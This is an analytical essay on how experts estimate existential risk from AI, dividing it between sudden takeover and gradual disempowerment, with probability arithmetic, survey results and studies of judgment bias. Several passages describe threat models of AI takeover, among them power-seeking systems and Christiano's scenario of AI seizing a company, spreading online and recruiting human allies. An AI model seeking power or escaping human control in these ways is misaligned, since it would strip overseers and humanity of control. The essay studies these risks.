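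By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the website Arbital. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably much stronger than he first appeared, so the later conditional probabilities should have been far higher than 50%. Trump's win doesn't prove that the 2% estimate from August 2015 was too low, since unlikely things happen.

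A chain can push an estimate down in three ways:

- **The premises share a cause.** Suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies are competent. If they are, each of six premises has a 10% chance of being true, and if they aren't, each has a 90% chance. Taken alone, every premise looks like a coin toss, and multiplying six coin tosses gives 1.6%. The real probability that all six are true is 0.5 × 0.1⁶ + 0.5 × 0.9⁶, or about 27%. Proper conditional probabilities would give the same result, because once premise 1 has come true, incompetence is the likely explanation and premise 2 rises to 82%. People often fail to adjust this far.
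- **People avoid very high probabilities.** Answering 97% feels overconfident, so a cautious person says 80%, and does so again at every step. Soares pointed out that moderate uncertainty drives a six-step estimate towards 1.6% and a three-step one towards 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format.
- **The chain leaves out other routes.** A laboratory might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2, or release one by accident. The product is then only a lower bound.

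Carlsmith raised all three problems in his report. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the format didn't matter, because he was trying to keep the versions consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. He also doubted that the missing routes made up anywhere near half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

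Carlsmith also wrote positive versions, which ask how likely each thing is to go right. Soares replied that these don't address his objection, because humanity still survives if any one of the premises fails. In a six-step positive version, answering 50% to each premise puts the chance of survival at 63 in 64. A better check would be an argument in which survival needs several things at once. Soares offered one in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he made up for illustration, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might well survive without all three. If so, this chain leaves out some routes to survival, much as the original leaves out some routes to catastrophe.

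Guessing the total directly can hide how many separate things have to happen, so it isn't obviously safer. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone estimating that probability should split it up. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* also defends the method. Yudkowsky had singled out Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that he had wanted it to work, so he had no motive to pile up obstacles. He added that listing the steps makes people think each one through and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how much can go wrong with a plan.

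The reviews suggest how large the effect is. Soares got 77% from three steps and 69% from six. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, against an overall median of 1%, although multiplying medians is unreliable. The more detailed calculation gives the lower answer each time, as Yudkowsky would predict, though other routes to catastrophe may account for part of the difference. But for Soares and Kokotajlo the difference is at most a factor of 1.5, while Kokotajlo's overall estimate is 130 times Aschenbrenner's. Most of the disagreement among reviewers therefore seems to come from different views about AI and society rather than from the arithmetic.

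### Multiplying the ways to survive

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite question: how could humanity survive? They describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
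- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any systems that do have destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The philosophers compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. As in Carlsmith's chain, each probability is conditional, so the figure for oversight assumes that the other three have already failed. They work through several imaginary forecasters:

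| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The first four columns are chances of success, so the calculation uses what is left over. For the alignment fan:

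0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%

The strong optimist considers each way of surviving nine times as likely as the pessimist does, and their final estimates differ by a factor of 6,561.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will exist. To keep the total risk below 5%, alignment and oversight must then together have at least a 75% chance of succeeding. The philosophers consider this a strong claim for an optimist to have to defend.

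It may not be as strong as they suggest. Carlsmith's 2021 numbers imply that once APS systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them, humanity has about a 90% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe by 2070. He reached that figure after a long analysis and was worried about the remaining 10%. But Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, which leaves far more time for alignment or oversight to fail.

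The philosophers also argue that their approach shifts the burden of proof, because skeptics have to explain how humanity will survive instead of just finding flaws in stories of doom. That may be true in a debate, but the arithmetic still favors the skeptics. Catastrophe still requires several things to happen, so giving each a middling probability makes it look unlikely. The philosophers mention that a category could be added for other survival stories. If the moderate optimist also gave that category a 50% chance, the risk would fall from 6.25% to 3.1%.

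Someone with no opinion at all, who answers 50% to everything, would get very different results from the different chains:

| Chain | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | 1.6% |
| Four ways of surviving that must all fail (Cappelen and colleagues) | 6.25% |
| Carlsmith's three premises | 12.5% |
| Three things that survival requires (Soares) | 87.5% |

### Which catastrophes a chain can count

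Carlsmith's chain covers more than a sudden takeover by one system. Premise 5 is about the combined effect of all power-seeking AI systems, which could build up over years. In his reply to Aschenbrenner, he imagined many powerful systems, each trying to maximize clicks on a different website. Humans lose their power as these systems compete, even though none rules the world.

Carlsmith's chain counts only catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, can happen without any such systems. Premise 4 would then be false, and the chain would not count the outcome as a catastrophe. It would also leave out a slow loss of control during an economic boom if no power-seeking system ever did a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith explicitly excluded cases in which AI empowers the wrong people, or in which misaligned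 systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power. One reviewer, Ben Levinstein, wanted more attention to the possibility that people would hand over power voluntarily. The 2070 deadline also excludes any loss of control that takes longer.

A person could therefore accept Carlsmith's 5% and still consider gradual loss without power-seeking AI either negligible or very likely. Lifland's own estimates narrow the range a little for him. In his review, he gave 30% for the six premises and about 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI, which leaves 5 to 10 percentage points for everything outside the chain. Those points cover gradual loss as well as deliberate misuse by humans and power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the premises.

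Cappelen and colleagues leave open how AI would destroy humanity but mention gradual economic disempowerment as one possibility. Their definition of destruction includes people losing the autonomy to make meaningful choices, but excludes a world in which AI holds political control and people still run their private lives. That world would still be a case of disempowerment if it were severe and permanent.

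Their four survival stories also focus on AI systems with bad goals. Oversight, for example, means finding and disabling systems that aim to destroy humanity, and there might be no such systems in an economy full of obedient AI. A forecaster who expects AI to do as it is told might give alignment a 90% chance and get a low total without considering whether obedient AI could push people out of the economy and government. To include that risk, she would need a separate chain, with steps such as AI replacing most workers, governments ceasing to depend on their citizens, and people failing to reverse either change. Christiano and Critch have each estimated the probability of more than one route to catastrophe, which makes a direct comparison possible.

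## How do experts divide the risk between sudden and gradual pathways?

Very few experts have published separate probabilities for different routes to an AI catastrophe, and most of those who did were not dividing them into sudden and gradual. Readers usually have to calculate each pathway's share of an expert's total risk estimate from numbers given for another purpose. Calculated this way, the gradual share ranges from about 5% to 80%. Part of that range is real disagreement, but much of it comes from experts putting the same scenario in different categories.

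### The 2020 survey of safety researchers

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance which kinds of catastrophe they found most likely, and 75 (56%) replied. The answers are now mainly of historical interest, since they predate ChatGPT and most of the writing on gradual disempowerment.

Every question assumed that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe. A respondent who put the total risk at 1% and one who put it at 90% could therefore give identical answers. They gave probabilities for five scenarios and for "other scenarios":

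- **Superintelligence:** one AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- **"Bang":** many influence-seeking AI systems fail catastrophically, as in the second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.
- **"Whimper":** humanity permanently loses some of its influence to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, as in the first part of the same essay.
- **War:** humans fight a war that would not have ended in catastrophe without AI.
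- **Misuse:** somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.

The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. These don't add up to 100% because the medians of separate parts generally don't add up to the total. For the same reason, the median for the first three scenarios combined was 50%, although their separate medians add up to at most 37.5%.

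Although the medians were similar, few of the researchers thought all five scenarios were about equally likely. Nearly two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The researchers also had little confidence in their own answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

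The "whimper" is the only clearly gradual scenario of the five, but its median of 10% to 12.5% does not measure the total share of gradual pathways. Clarke and his colleagues told respondents to count it only if neither the superintelligence scenario nor the "bang" occurred. Suppose a respondent imagines 100 catastrophes. In 30 of them, people slowly lose influence to systems that pursue the wrong measures, and in 20 of those 30, influence-seeking systems eventually seize control. Under the survey's rule, she should enter 20% for the "bang" and 10% for the "whimper". But in some of those 20, people might have lost the ability to take back control before the seizure, which would make the pathway gradual.

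The scenarios also didn't clearly cover a slow loss of control to AI systems that do exactly what their owners ask. A respondent worried about that would probably have chosen "other". Some people described their "other" scenarios in comments, and most of these had never appeared in public. So the "whimper" answers are better read as a minimum for the gradual share, and we can't tell from the survey how much larger the true share was.

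Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they now gave the superintelligence scenario a lower probability than when they entered the field, which suggests that opinion has changed over time. They may still think the scenario is plausible but have decided that something else is likely to happen first.

### Christiano's figures from 2023

Christiano's 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI is the sum of several smaller estimates:

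| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter ones that later do | 7% |
| Most humans die for another reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity damages its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia, collective madness or unwise commitments | 15% |
| **Total** | **46%** |

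Christiano attributes 22 of the 46 percentage points to AI takeover and 24 to everything else. He separates catastrophes in which AI ends up in charge from those in which it doesn't, and either kind can be fast or slow. The 24 points, 52% of the total, are therefore not an estimate of the gradual share.

A nuclear war made more likely by AI belongs in the 9% and could be over in a day. Unwise commitments might include a single treaty or constitution that nobody can undo, making its adoption the decisive event. A permanent dystopia could begin with a coup. Some takeovers, by contrast, are gradual. Christiano's "whimper" scenario ends with AI systems running the world, and the later takeover by smarter AI, estimated at 7%, could easily follow a slow handover.

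The gradual share in his numbers therefore depends on assumptions that he didn't supply:

- If half of the last 15 points are gradual and nothing else is, the share is 16%.
- If all of those 15 points are gradual, it is 33%.
- If the 7 points for later takeovers are gradual as well, it is 48%.

The ten-year limit may also exclude some slow failures. Christiano thought nearly all of the takeover risk fell within ten years of powerful AI, but he said nothing similar about the other risks.

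He warned against taking any of these figures too seriously. He described them as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. Only the 15% for a takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his work, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. For the other estimates, which mostly determine the gradual share, he described himself as someone who had "thought about it a bit in passing".

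Another person who replied with their own estimates thought takeover was about as likely as Christiano did, but was more skeptical of catastrophes without one because they believed the world is robust and derailing it would take active effort. Someone with this view will assign most of the risk to takeover, even without a strong opinion about how quickly it would happen.

### The coin flip of November 2026

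Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and in November 2026 gave three public lectures in Toronto, speaking only for himself. In the first, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly as they could and in the easiest way.

He hoped the real probability was much lower, because he didn't expect developers to take the fastest route. He still called the risk "exceptionally high" with realistic policy responses, but didn't give a number. He said no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could settle whether the right answer was 10%, 50% or 90%.

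Press reports didn't always keep the condition. *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), a report in the Mexican newspaper El Diario de Sonora, placed his 50% estimate next to his remark about effective policies and regulation, so a reader would think he expected even odds with those policies in place.

Someone who compares the coin flip with the 22% from 2023 will conclude that Christiano's estimate has more than doubled. But the 22% allowed for realistic efforts to prevent a takeover, and the coin flip doesn't. In 2023 he had also discussed what would happen without such efforts, and that is a much closer comparison:

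| When | Assumption | Period | Probability of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Realistic efforts to prevent it | Mostly within ten years of powerful AI | 22% |
| 2023 | No effort to prevent it | While humans are still building the AI | About 50% |
| 2026 | Fastest and easiest development | None attached to the figure | About 50% |
| 2026 | Realistic policy | Next three years | "Exceptionally high" |
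| 2026 | Current trajectory | Next year | Closer to 10% than 1% |

The two conditional estimates are the same, although their conditions differ somewhat, since a company could build AI as fast as possible and still make some effort to keep control of it. Christiano doubted in 2023 that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption. Even so, the coin-flip estimate alone is not evidence that he became more pessimistic about what happens if people take few precautions.

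He does seem to have become more worried about how soon it could happen. The last row of the table comes from a podcast interview he gave that month, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized. In it, Christiano said that progress had been far faster than he had anticipated and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development didn't slow down. A risk of around 10% in a single year is very high compared with his 2023 total of 22%, which covered a period beginning only once powerful AI existed.

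His figures for 2026 fit together reasonably well. If the chance of superintelligence within a year is one in three, and the coin flip applies once it exists, the risk of a takeover is:

1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 17%

In the same interview he said the risk over the next year would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. The calculation is only a rough check, because a takeover could come more than a year from now or begin with systems that are not yet superintelligent.

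His shorter deadlines were less consistent. He spoke of meaningful risk within six to 12 months on the first night, but BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he said six to 18 months on the second.

The 2026 figures don't update the other half of his earlier estimate. The lectures were about takeover, which he defined as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions that humans make today. Under this definition, a US president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military. The definition covers both sudden and gradual pathways, but the scenario he described is fairly fast. In it, AI systems take control of one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies until they displace humanity.

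### Critch's two stages

Critch's 2024 estimates come closest to a direct split. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050 at 85%. Of that, 35 percentage points came from humanity losing control of one of the first few artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems. The other 50 came from people keeping control at that stage but gradually handing over the Earth to AI afterwards, as automated industries replace the ones that keep humans alive.

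The gradual share follows directly:

50% ÷ 85% ≈ 59%

Critch defined the two parts so that they could be added without double counting. When a reader asked whether they overlapped, he explained that a loss of control that leads to industrial replacement and then extinction counts only towards the 35%. He considers the loss of control the main cause in that case, because nobody can prevent the extinction afterwards.

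His second figure was high partly because he expected between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate an economy that no longer serves humans, and expected that minority to gain power as the economy changed. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, some of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. These conversations are some evidence that such people exist in AI development, but weaker evidence that they are numerous. They also don't show that the minority would prevail over everyone else, which the 50% estimate requires.

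The same reader doubted that the slow process would kill everyone before something faster did. The reader argued that any technology advanced enough to run an economy without people would also make it easy to kill them quickly, by accident or on purpose. Critch agreed that extinctions completed within about the next decade would mostly involve a loss of control. In the slower extinctions, he expected the last people to die later, between 2040 and 2050.

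Both of his figures are for extinction only. His 15% chance of survival includes any chance that humanity survives but permanently loses its influence, which would still be an existential catastrophe. His estimates don't show how likely he thought this was, or which pathway would lead to it.

Critch and Christiano would also sort some scenarios differently. Suppose humanity controls the first AGI systems but cedes the economy to their successors, which pursue their own aims and use up the resources people need. Critch would include this in the gradual 50%, while Christiano would probably include it in the 22% for takeover. If those successors were instead obeying a few owners who didn't care about everyone else, Christiano might not call it a takeover.

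### How an early catastrophe hides a later one

Critch's 50% understates how dangerous he thought the second stage would be. Humanity can reach that stage only if it survives the first, and he gave that a 65% chance. The probability of gradual extinction *given* survival of the first stage is therefore:

50% ÷ 65% ≈ 77%

Medical statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. A patient who dies of a heart attack at 60 can't die of cancer at 80, so if doctors get better at treating heart attacks, more patients will die of cancer even though cancer is no more dangerous. Similarly, an early AI catastrophe rules out a later one. The more likely someone thinks the early one is, the smaller the share of the risk left for gradual pathways.

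The table below keeps Critch's 77% fixed and varies only the risk in the first stage. The third row is his actual estimate.

| Early loss of control | Gradual extinction | Total | Gradual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 77% | 100% |
| 10% | 69% | 79% | 87% |
| 35% | 50% | 85% | 59% |
| 70% | 23% | 93% | 25% |

A long period of coexistence with AGI is equally dangerous in all four rows, but the gradual share falls from 100% to 25%. A low gradual share can therefore mean that someone thinks slow failures are unlikely, or that they expect humanity to be dead before a slow failure could finish.

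The table also shows why the shares are a poor guide to how much a precaution would help. Critch assigned 35 percentage points of his 85% total to early loss of control, but preventing it completely would lower the total only to 77%, rather than 50%, because most of the worlds saved from it would later be lost through the gradual pathway. Preventing the gradual pathway completely would lower the total to 35%.

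This assumes the 77% would stay the same, which it might not. Critch thought regulation could reduce the early risk by prohibiting fully automated AI research. A world able to enforce that ban might also be better at protecting the industries people depend on, which would reduce the second risk too. But if humanity survived the first stage through luck, with careless companies and weak governments still in place, the second risk would probably be as high as before.

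Christiano's 2023 figures show the same effect if takeover is treated as the earlier danger. He gave 24% to failures other than takeover and 78% to no takeover happening, so the risk of another failure if there was no takeover was 24% ÷ 78%, or about 31%. If he raised the chance of takeover from 22% to 50% but still put this risk at 31%, the overall chance of other failures would fall to about 15%, and their share of the total risk would fall from 52% to 24%.

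A forecast's deadline can also make the gradual pathway seem relatively less likely. Critch assigned 28 of the 35 points for early loss of control to the years before 2030, meaning that events in those years would make extinction inevitable. He assigned 40 of the 50 points for the gradual pathway to the 2030s. At most 10 could fall before 2030, so the gradual share of a forecast limited to that period would be no more than 10 ÷ 38, or 26%. If the forecast runs to 2050, the same estimates give a gradual share of 59%.

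### Splits from 2025 and 2026

Experts still rarely split their estimates explicitly, even those who study gradual disempowerment. In an August 2025 interview for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, how his probability of doom divided between acute and gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud gave a total of 70% to 80% by 2100 but didn't divide it.

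Dividing the risk between sudden and gradual pathways might not have meant much in his case. He thinks the most likely future starts with gradual disempowerment, perhaps until much of the military is automated and citizens have little connection to the state. After that he expects a faster loss of power, such as a coup or a takeover by misaligned AI. Like any coup that follows years of delegation, this sequence could count as either sudden or gradual.

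His total also depends heavily on what he values. He used "doom" to mean a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, including one where more competitive beings have replaced humans. If he considered it good in itself for such beings to flourish, he said, his probability of doom would be only 5% or 10%, roughly a tenth of his total, even though he would expect the same things to happen.

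*Gradual Disempowerment* also prompted an essay, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which considers scenarios in which every human loses power even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment. It guesses that these scenarios are ten times less likely than "extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe". Assuming these three kinds of catastrophe are the only ones, the scenarios make up 1 in 11 of the total risk, or about 9%, if the ratio compares them with the other two kinds combined. If each of the other two is ten times as likely, they make up 1 in 21, or about 5%.

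The essay describes these notes as very rough and based on a couple of days' thought. The 5% to 9% also covers only one kind of gradual catastrophe. If ordinary citizens slowly lose their influence while a few officials and owners of capital keep theirs, the essay counts that as power concentration. It would count a slow failure caused by mildly misaligned AI as misalignment.

A participant in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* gave almost the opposite split, with about 40% for "gradual disempowerment / extreme power concentration and loss of democracy" and about 10% for a direct takeover by scheming AI after precautions. If those were the only two possibilities, the first would have an 80% share. But the first category includes the concentration of power that the essay excludes, so the gap between 5% and 80% may greatly overstate how much the two people disagree.

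To illustrate the effect of sorting, the last two columns of the table show where two scenarios would most naturally go. In the first, people hand over the economy to AI for fifteen years, after which the systems revolt and kill everyone. In the second, obedient AI slowly leaves a few owners in permanent control of everyone else.

| Estimate | Gradual share | Handover, then revolt | Obedient AI, a few owners |
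|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 survey | 10–12.5% (median for the "whimper" only) | "Bang" | "Other" |
| Christiano (2023) | Not determined | Takeover | Other failures |
| Critch (2024) | 59% | Gradual, if the first AGI systems stayed under control | Survival |
| *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* | 5–9% (one kind only) | Misalignment | Power concentration |
| Forum participant | 80% (with power concentration) | Direct takeover | Gradual |

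Only Critch would call the first scenario gradual, and only the forum participant would call the second one gradual. Averaging the shares in the second column would combine answers to five different questions.

Lists of AI dangers usually don't help divide the risk, because their categories overlap. The Windows on Theory blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026) divides bad outcomes into families that include misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power, and notes that they are not mutually exclusive. Anyone splitting the risk among these families would have to decide which one each overlapping case counts towards.

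A project at AI Safety Camp, a research program for people new to the field, could eventually produce more estimates that separate sudden from gradual pathways. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a tree of the routes by which AI might threaten humanity. Visitors set a probability for each route and can see how much each assumption affects their total. If enough experts filled in the tree, their answers would at least use the same categories.

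Some people have separated early extinction from the rest of their p(doom), but the date of extinction doesn't show whether the pathway is sudden or gradual. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has given about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050, which is at least three-quarters of his total. Extinction by that date could still result from a gradual pathway. Both of Critch's pathways end in extinction by 2050, and he considered the gradual one more likely.

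### The causes that language models name

The largest recent set of answers about causes comes from AI. When Julian Kauk of the University of Jena asked 241 language models for their estimates in November 2026, he also had them choose the most likely primary cause of the catastrophe from four options. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the answers at the models' default settings were:

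| Cause | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Rogue AI (humans fail to control systems more intelligent than themselves) | 88% |
| AI race (competition leads people to deploy unsafe AI or cede control to it) | 10% |
| Organizational failures, such as accidents and leaks | 1% |
| Malicious use | 0% |

Each model could name only one cause, so the 88% for rogue AI is its share of first choices, not the probability the models assign to it. If every model put the probability of rogue AI at 55% and of a race at 45%, all of them would choose rogue AI, and the table would show no answers for a race.

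The options don't correspond to sudden and gradual pathways either. The description of an AI race includes companies automating human labor until society depends on AI, which is gradual, and accidents in automated warfare, which could be sudden. The description of rogue AI includes systems that pursue flawed objectives to an extreme, which could produce Christiano's "whimper" as easily as a quick takeover. The options also didn't include "other", which had the highest median among the human specialists in 2020.

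Even with better options, the models' choices of cause would be no more independent of human opinion than their 10% estimate. Of their explanations, 18% cited surveys, experts or forecasters. Their probabilities were also suspiciously close together: the middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, whereas the middle 90% of estimates from human researchers who answered the same question ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk concludes that the models probably repeat an average of what people have written, shaped by their training.

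The same explanation would account for the agreement about rogue AI. If people have written more about it than about other causes, it will tend to appear in models' answers whether or not it is the most likely one. Clarke and his colleagues noticed a similar imbalance in 2020, when the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the other four, although the median researcher considered it about as likely as each of them.

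## Are slow failures given too little weight?

Jay Chooi, who runs Robocurve, a company that tracks progress in robotics, worries about gradual disempowerment more than anything else about AI. Many people talk about rogue AI hacking its way to power, but the possibility that AI could take over just by automating everything, as its owners intended, "is not in the mainstream consciousness", Chooi said in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

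Experts know that slow failures are possible, but their estimates could still underrate them in two ways. Some questions leave slow failures out, so experts who worry about them can't include that risk in their answers. When a question does cover them, experts may overlook them or think them less likely than they are. Arithmetic is enough to show the first problem. The evidence for the second comes mostly from experiments about car trouble, hospital patients and causes of death, and hardly anybody has repeated them with forecasts about AI.

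### Counting deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute defines both extinction and global catastrophe by deaths, so a slow decline can continue for a very long time without meeting either definition.

Suppose the population shrinks by 1% a year. The losses over five years and over a century are:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A steady population decline meets the test of a 10% fall within five years only if it is faster than about 2.1% a year. At 1% a year, nearly two-thirds of humanity would be gone after a century without the test being met. At 2% a year, eight billion people would become about 1.1 billion over the same period, and the test would still not be met.

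These figures generously count every missing person as a death. If the population shrank because people could no longer afford children, there might be no extra deaths. The extinction question would also do little to capture such a decline, since a population of eight billion that shrinks by 1% a year takes almost 2,300 years to die out.

The test is hard for sudden disasters to meet too. Astral Codex Ten notes that it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify. Still, a sudden AI catastrophe that killed most people would count, while a gradual one could do as much damage without ever meeting the test.

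Ord's definition of existential catastrophe has a similar effect, because it excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum", as Kasirzadeh notes.

An expert can give a low probability of mass death from AI and still take slow failures seriously. She might put 3% on a quick catastrophe that kills most people and 6% on a slow, permanent loss of control that kills few. Her correct answer to the institute's question about mass death is 3%. It would be a mistake to quote that figure as her total risk from AI and conclude that she isn't worried about slow failures.

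### Deadlines

A forecast that ends on a set date leaves out any catastrophe that would happen after that date, and slow failures tend to finish late. In Critch's estimates, the gradual share is at most 26% for a forecast that ends in 2030 and 59% for one that ends in 2050.

People who disagree about the risk from AI can also give closer estimates when the question covers a longer period. After its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that people concerned about AI and people skeptical of the danger differed by roughly 20 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also estimated the chance that, within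 the next thousand years, AI will cause a major decline in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction. The concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%.

The skeptics also think AI could do harm, and at least part of their disagreement with the concerned group is about how soon the harm will come and how bad it will be. We can't tell whether timing or severity matters more, because the second question had both a later deadline and a broader outcome than the first. It also didn't separate sudden harm from gradual harm, and both could occur within its thousand-year period.

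A deadline of about a century may have little effect, since AI Impacts' 100-year limit barely lowered researchers' estimates. A deadline of ten or twenty years is a more serious problem for assessing gradual pathways.

### Blaming something else

If AI-run companies outbid farmers for land and water, food prices could rise, several poor countries could have famines, and two of them could fight a war over a river. Doctors would record deaths from hunger and gunshot wounds, and historians might write about drought and bad government. A forecaster asked about deaths caused by AI might leave out all of these, even though AI started the process, but would have no difficulty counting deaths from a pathogen released by a superintelligent system.

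The way researchers divide up AI risks may lead them to give slow failures too little weight. Misinformation, surveillance and job losses usually count as "social" or "ethical" risks rather than existential ones because they seem more local and easier to recover from. Kasirzadeh points to a 2023 CNN interview in which Hinton said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. If Kasirzadeh is right that such harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, many of the people who know most about its early stages work in a separate field, and surveys of existential risk may not reach them.

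The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts provide a rough check on whether experts attribute AI deaths to other causes. If they do, their estimates of the risk from everything except AI should be higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. Those estimates are about 5% by 2100 in both cases. This is mild evidence that experts aren't misattributing AI deaths, though rapid progress might also prevent some other disasters and cancel out the effect. The panel's question also required mass death within five years, which would have excluded most slow declines whatever their cause.

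### The missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) examines what happens when the person drawing the tree leaves out some branches.

Their tree showed why a car might not start. It had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many out of every 100 delays each branch would cause.

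One group saw the full tree, and another saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The car problems on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch's share should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%. It only doubled, according to the researchers' later account (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*). Fewer than ten of the 39 percentage points that should have moved there did. The rest went to the three remaining branches, which made them look more important than they had in the full tree.

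In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. So omitting a cause can lower the estimated total risk as well as distort the share assigned to each cause.

Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly as the students. In a later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but still did not adjust fully for what was missing.

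Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for why people underestimate causes left off a fault tree. People may not think of the missing causes (availability), may be unsure which branch a problem belongs to (ambiguity), or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). All three could plausibly affect a survey about AI. If the form lists superintelligence, war and terrorism, a researcher may forget about gradual disempowerment, put part of it under war, or assume that the organizers had a good reason to omit it.

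### Descriptions and events

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler presented in *Support Theory* (1994), generalizes the fault-tree result. According to the theory, people assign probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If *s* is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind, the judged probability of A rather than B is:

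*s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Breaking a description into named parts, or "unpacking" it, usually increases its support. If "a sudden AI takeover" has a support of 6 and "any other AI catastrophe" has a support of 2, a person who assumes that some AI catastrophe happens would give the second description a probability of 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. The second description could instead be replaced with three: people lose their place in the economy, governments stop needing their citizens, and culture stops serving human interests. If each of these has a support of 2, together they get 6 ÷ 12, or 50%, although they include nothing that "any other AI catastrophe" didn't already cover.

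Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect among doctors. They described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that added appendicitis and two other conditions. All of them knew that the patient had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100%. With the short list, "none of the above" got an average of 50%. With the long list, the three added conditions and "none of the above" got a total of 69%, and the average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

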